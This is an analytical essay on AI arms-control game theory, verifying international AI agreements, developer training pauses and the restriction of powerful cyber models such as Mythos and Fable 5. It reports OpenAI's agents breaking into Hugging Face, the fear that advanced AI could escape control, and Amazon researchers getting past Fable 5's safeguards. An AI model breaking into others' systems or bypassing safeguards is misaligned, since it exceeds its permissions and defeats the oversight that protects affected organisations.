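The left side is the monitoring needed to deter cheating. It rises with the temptation to cheat, *ξ*, and falls with *w*, the number of months in which the other side can still respond. The right side is the most monitoring a country will pay for, where *C* is its payoff from cooperating, *R* its payoff from racing and *η* the cost of each unit of monitoring. With Gan's example numbers, a deal requires that the other side have at least 6.9 months to respond. Its response time drops below this minimum 18.9 months into the pause, far short of five years. Halving the cost of monitoring delays the drop to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out a deal from the start.

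The deal may not feel safe even while it holds. The minimum monitoring makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a breakout by the follower would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. If the countries bought all the monitoring they were willing to pay for, the chance of success on the first day would still be about 51 per cent. A leader that judges its safety by the worst its rival could do will feel badly exposed, like Row in Deng and Conitzer's game.

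Gan presents these numbers as illustrations, not estimates. The result also depends on assuming that a temporary lead is decisive. In the model, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would overtake the paused leader, but after restarting, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. A leader that cared only about finishing first would therefore have much less to fear.

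### Where AI differs from weapons

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as the sensor readings they took under the 1987 missile treaty. It adds that no comparable method can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

Inspectors can check limits on AI partly by tracking chips, which are scarce and use a lot of electricity. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them draws as much power as a small city. But a finished model is only a file, so if a state says it has deleted one, inspectors can't prove that nobody kept a copy. An open-weight model may already be on thousands of computers. Limits on new training are therefore much easier to check than the deletion of existing models, which favours agreements that stop growth early.

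Knowledge is equally hard to take back. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends keeping training methods secret but says companies' security probably could not keep out well-resourced states. It also suggests capping computer code at 5 per cent of a model's training data. This should make models worse at automating AI research, which the paper treats as dangerous, but probably also at ordinary programming. Nuclear weapons designers remember their work too, but a bomb also requires enriched uranium or plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI is the chip, which has many peaceful uses.

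Giving up the means of attack before the means of defence would also be difficult. A model that finds flaws in software can help one country repair its power grid and another break into it. A state that gives up such a model loses a means of defence as well as a means of attack, and its rival can't tell which of the two the state wanted to keep.

The most important difference from arms reductions is that rivals may fear the AI system itself as well as each other. A state that secretly builds more missiles does not usually expect to lose control of them. If both governments believe that a more advanced AI could escape control, cheating also endangers the cheater. This accounts for much of the cooperation in Gan's model. In his example, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries pause and 40 per cent if both race. If the risk were 10 per cent whatever they did, deterring a breakout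 on the first day would take about four times as much monitoring as either would pay for, and the deal would fail at once.

Fear of AI can therefore partly substitute for a guarantee, but only if both sides feel it and each knows that the other does. Semafor reports that some critics of Plan A dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. A government that agreed with them would see a pause mainly as the loss of an advantage. Scher and colleagues wrote that as of mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to halt AI development.

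### Inspection and secrets

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check how a rival uses large numbers of chips. Three use security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Any of the six could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a rival that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all of them.

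Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods for verifying AI limits until engineers have done much more work on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how loyal a cheating state's staff are and how well those staff lie.

Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. But a rival may fear this access most, since an inspector inside a data centre might steal the models or learn how to sabotage it. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in arms control, but Gan's model omits it by counting only the financial cost of monitoring. One promising compromise would limit how much data can flow in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions but not to train large models efficiently, and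 inspectors would not need to see any code.

Citizens may also have reason to object. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers. They answer that superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater threat to freedom, which is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence soon.

### What developers have done

AI companies have already faced a version of this problem without a treaty. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is consistent with a fear that restraint would leave the company exposed, but also with a purely commercial motive, since a company that falls behind loses customers.

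Later that year, developers paused some training, though no rival promised to do the same. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after further incidents. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

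These pauses suggest that a company can, for a while, fear its own systems more than its rivals. They are weaker evidence that a company would accept a long pause, because pausing for a few weeks gives up little of a lead measured in months. The companies also had other reasons to pause, since they had reputations to protect and the incidents gave regulators a reason to act.

Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they would like to go more slowly, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI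 promised to match that commitment and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

Anthropic and OpenAI offered to take steps on their own that would slow them only a little, and left the steps that would slow them more until others agreed. This makes sense for a company that fears being overtaken, but also for one that wants credit for caution without slowing down much. A binding limit on every serious competitor would help distinguish these motives because it would remove most of the danger of going first. A company that still opposed the limit would probably have other reasons, such as lost sales or a belief that the risks are small.

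Companies also have an interest in making governments afraid of foreign rivals. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists seem to have turned Congress away from regulating AI by warning that tough rules would let China take the lead. The argument may be correct, but lobbyists would have reason to make it even if it were wrong.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That reason involves both security and commerce, since the lead helps the armed forces and American companies.

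At about the same time, he and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which was to meet again in November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the agreement, which nearly match except that Washington calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

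On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Shenzhen summit later that month would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times, and said the talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

The channel resembles part of the second stage in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The published terms don't include the rest of that stage, in which governments would report on their data centres and give notice of large training runs. The channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, which is a danger now that AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers. But it wouldn't reveal whether either government was secretly training a stronger model.

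## What happens when access to a powerful AI model is restricted or withdrawn?

States may one day limit AI by treaty, but a developer or a single government can already decide who may use an existing model. Model access is the permission and technical ability to use an AI model or some of its functions. It matters a great deal to defenders, the people who protect computer networks, because a model that finds software flaws can help them fix those flaws and can also help attackers break in. In 2026, American companies and the US government restricted access to such models in four ways.

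| Restriction | Example from 2026 | What a defender is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Never granting access | Most European banks could not use Claude Mythos Preview | The tools it already had |
| Narrowing functions | Claude Fable 5 blocks many requests about cybersecurity | The model's other abilities |
| Limiting users | OpenAI keeps GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions for a small group | A version that refuses advanced cyber requests, unless it belongs to the group |
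| Withdrawing a model in use | Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Whatever it repaired while it had them |

Withdrawal most resembles disarmament. If a security team has rebuilt its routines around a model and let other tools lapse, losing the model can leave the team worse off for a while than if it had never had it. But the flaws the team has already repaired stay repaired. A bank that used a model for two months may therefore be safer than an identical bank that never had it, yet feel worse because it has lost the model.

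Other people may feel safer when a model is withdrawn. A small hospital with no one to run such a model gains little from access, and may be glad if criminals have one fewer tool.

### Banks without Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to fix flaws before other developers had equally capable models. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

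On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, some of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking, reporting and repairing them now took longer than finding them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. By September ENISA was testing the newer Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

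European banks had to wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and their supervisors complained. In *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, Canepa reports that Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, said in April that banks understood the threat but could not test which of their weaknesses the model would find. Without access, he said, "you naturally find yourself in very difficult waters". He also worried that companies might come to depend on help from the state.

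In May, Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, said that lack of access made it even more critical for banks to act. CNA's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks* also reports that large American banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses the model had flagged, and that Japan's three largest banks expected access within about two weeks. Criminals can choose which bank to attack, so a European bank could reasonably feel more exposed as banks elsewhere fixed their systems.

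European banks had not joined Glasswing, but repairs by its partners also protected them, because the banks run many of the same operating systems and web browsers as everyone else. However, the model had not examined the programs that each bank writes for itself.

Lack of access accounts for only part of the danger. The European Central Bank's latest review found deficiencies at 92 per cent of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores (Walker, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, 2026). Elderson had said in May that supervisors had been raising a range of cybersecurity problems with banks for years (The Irish Times, *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws*, 2026). A bank that is slow to install security updates can fix that without access to Mythos.

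### The 18-day suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests.

Three days later, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular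 frontier model.

The US government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. But it also conceded that someone would probably find a much broader bypass eventually, which gives a cautious government some reason to act early.

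Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day with tighter limits. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

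The episode was a mild test of how withdrawal affects defenders. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few teams are likely to have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. The National Law Review warned that companies that had built Fable 5 into their own tools might face interruptions even if all their staff were American. A team that loses a model after two years of daily use would probably suffer much more.

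OpenAI restricted its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, from the start. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. OpenAI has said it plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. Defenders outside the group may resent being excluded, but they didn't lose anything they had been using when Astra launched.

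### Reactions in Europe

Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) described the June order as a "wake-up call". Mitk, an Armenian news site, published many of the same reactions. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that depends on others for its technology could be cut off overnight. Al Carns, who had resigned as Britain's armed forces minister that week, said British companies and hospitals had been testing the model and no longer could.

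The European Commission said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Researchers disagreed about how Europe should respond. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete, and proposed securing access through contracts backed by credible trade threats. A contract would help if a company changed its mind, but the company would still have to obey its own government, which is why Röttger also proposed trade threats. In a July action plan, the Commission acknowledged that opaque processes often determine who gets the most capable models (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

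None of these statements comes from a survey, so we can't use them to measure how safe excluded banks, hospitals or security firms felt. Theurer was asking for access, and several of the politicians wanted more money for European technology, so each had a reason to stress the danger. A politician spoke for the hospitals.

Companies' behaviour suggests less alarm. Francesca Musiani, a researcher quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, says most European businesses still prioritise fast AI adoption and performance over full control of their AI or data. They may think another shutdown is unlikely, or they may fear one but have no better alternative, since the strongest French developer, Mistral, has fallen far behind, according to Jonas Geiping, another researcher cited by The Decoder.

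### Attackers with other models

An order to stop using an AI model restricts only those who obey it. If a bank in Frankfurt loses access to Fable 5, a criminal gang can still use an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. The bank is then in much the same position as the communities in Jonglei that gave up their guns before their neighbours did.

How badly off the bank is depends on how good the gang's model is. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

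AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, each measuring a particular skill, and on simulated attacks on whole networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In the simulations, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the leaders even when it was new, so the estimate of 4 to 7 months somewhat understates its lag. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has fewer of them. They also lack the active defenders that a well-protected network would have.

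The lag may be longer for the most capable models. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

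### A defender with six months of repairs

Suppose a bank loses access to a new model on the day it is released, and needs 6 months to repair its systems without it. If attackers get an equally capable model after 4 months, the bank is exposed for 2 months. If they get one after 7 months, the bank finishes its repairs a month before then and is never exposed.

AISI measures the lag from the closed model's release, not from when a defender loses access. If the bank loses access 3 months after release and still has 6 months of repairs to do, attackers may have an equal model only 1 to 4 months later. The table adds two other cases, assuming the repairs would take 3 months with the model's help.

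| What happens | Exposure if attackers catch up 4 months after release | Exposure if they catch up 7 months after release |
|---|---|---|
| The bank loses access on release day | 2 months | None |
| It loses access 3 months after release, with 6 months of repairs left | 5 months | 2 months |
| It keeps access and attackers have none | None | None |
| Everyone has full access from release day, attackers included | 3 months | 3 months |

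The bottom row is the case for restricting access. If anyone can use a powerful model without safeguards, attackers have it at once, and even a bank that uses it well is exposed until its repairs are done. An excluded bank can be better off than that. Let *r* be the time its repairs take without the model, *w* the time they take with it, and *L* the number of months before attackers catch up. Shutting out both the bank and the attackers on release day leaves the bank exposed for less time than letting both in if

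*r* − *w* < *L*.

The restriction slows the bank's repairs by 3 months and the attackers by at least 4, so the bank gains. If the repairs took 9 months without the model, the restriction would slow them by 6 months, leaving the bank worse off if attackers caught up after 4 months but still better off if they needed 7.

Developers rarely have to choose between unrestricted access and none. Anthropic intended its safeguards on Fable 5 to let everyone use the model while denying attackers its most dangerous abilities. If the safeguards work, wide access adds little risk. If someone finds a general way to bypass them, the developer of a closed model can still switch it off. People who fear attackers more than they value the model have good reason to want the developer to keep that ability.

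The example leaves out that the bank can also use an open-weight model once one catches up, provided that the bank's own rules allow a Chinese model. After 4 months the bank would have a third of its repairs left, and with the open-weight model it could finish them in one month instead of two.

### Substitutes for lost access

Vetted access does best in the example because it keeps the model with defenders and away from most attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried it. According to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three levels of access since October, and the company aims to answer applications within seven business days. The newsletter's author describes being blocked by Claude one morning and approved for wider use that afternoon.

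Deciding who counts as a defender is a new source of power for AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for the company's highest level of access. Anthropic may reject organisations because of the laws they operate under, or because they mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or police. It can also narrow or withdraw access after granting it. The Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 in June even though they had passed Anthropic's checks.

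Advance notice would reduce the harm a withdrawal does to defenders, but they got none in June. With one month's notice, the bank in the example could do a third of its repairs while it still had the model. It would finish after 5 months instead of 6, so if attackers caught up after 4 months, it would be exposed for 1 month instead of 2. A government that believed attackers were already getting past the safeguards would be unlikely to agree to leave the model running for everyone, but it could cut off the public at once and give vetted defenders another month. Anthropic already gives notice of smaller changes. For example, users at the lowest level have until 15 December to adopt stronger sign-in security, but the programme's help page mentions no notice period for losing access.

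In June, defenders could still fall back on a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's tests suggest that it could also find the particular flaws in the Amazon report. It is a poorer substitute against an attacker with a model as strong as Mythos, because the defender would miss the flaws that only a stronger model can find.

Defenders who are not allowed to use the model can still receive findings from those who are. Elderson hoped American banks would tell European ones what they had learned, and Anthropic agreed to brief the European Commission and the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance officials from the G20 countries. Since 21 August, business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their own code. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), they receive a list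 of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model instructions, which makes it harder for a malicious customer to steer it towards an attack. Unlike briefings and shared repairs, a scan covers a bank's own programs. But the bank has to let an American company's model read its code, and a new export order could stop the service as suddenly as the last one stopped Fable 5.

Anthropic says repairs are now the part of the work that takes longest, and it has funded help with them. In April it gave $4 million to organisations that secure open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. In August it offered another $35 million in credits for using Claude, which, unlike the donations, would lose their value if access ended. Once a volunteer has repaired a widely used program, the repair also protects banks and hospitals that install it, including those in countries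 where nobody may use the model.
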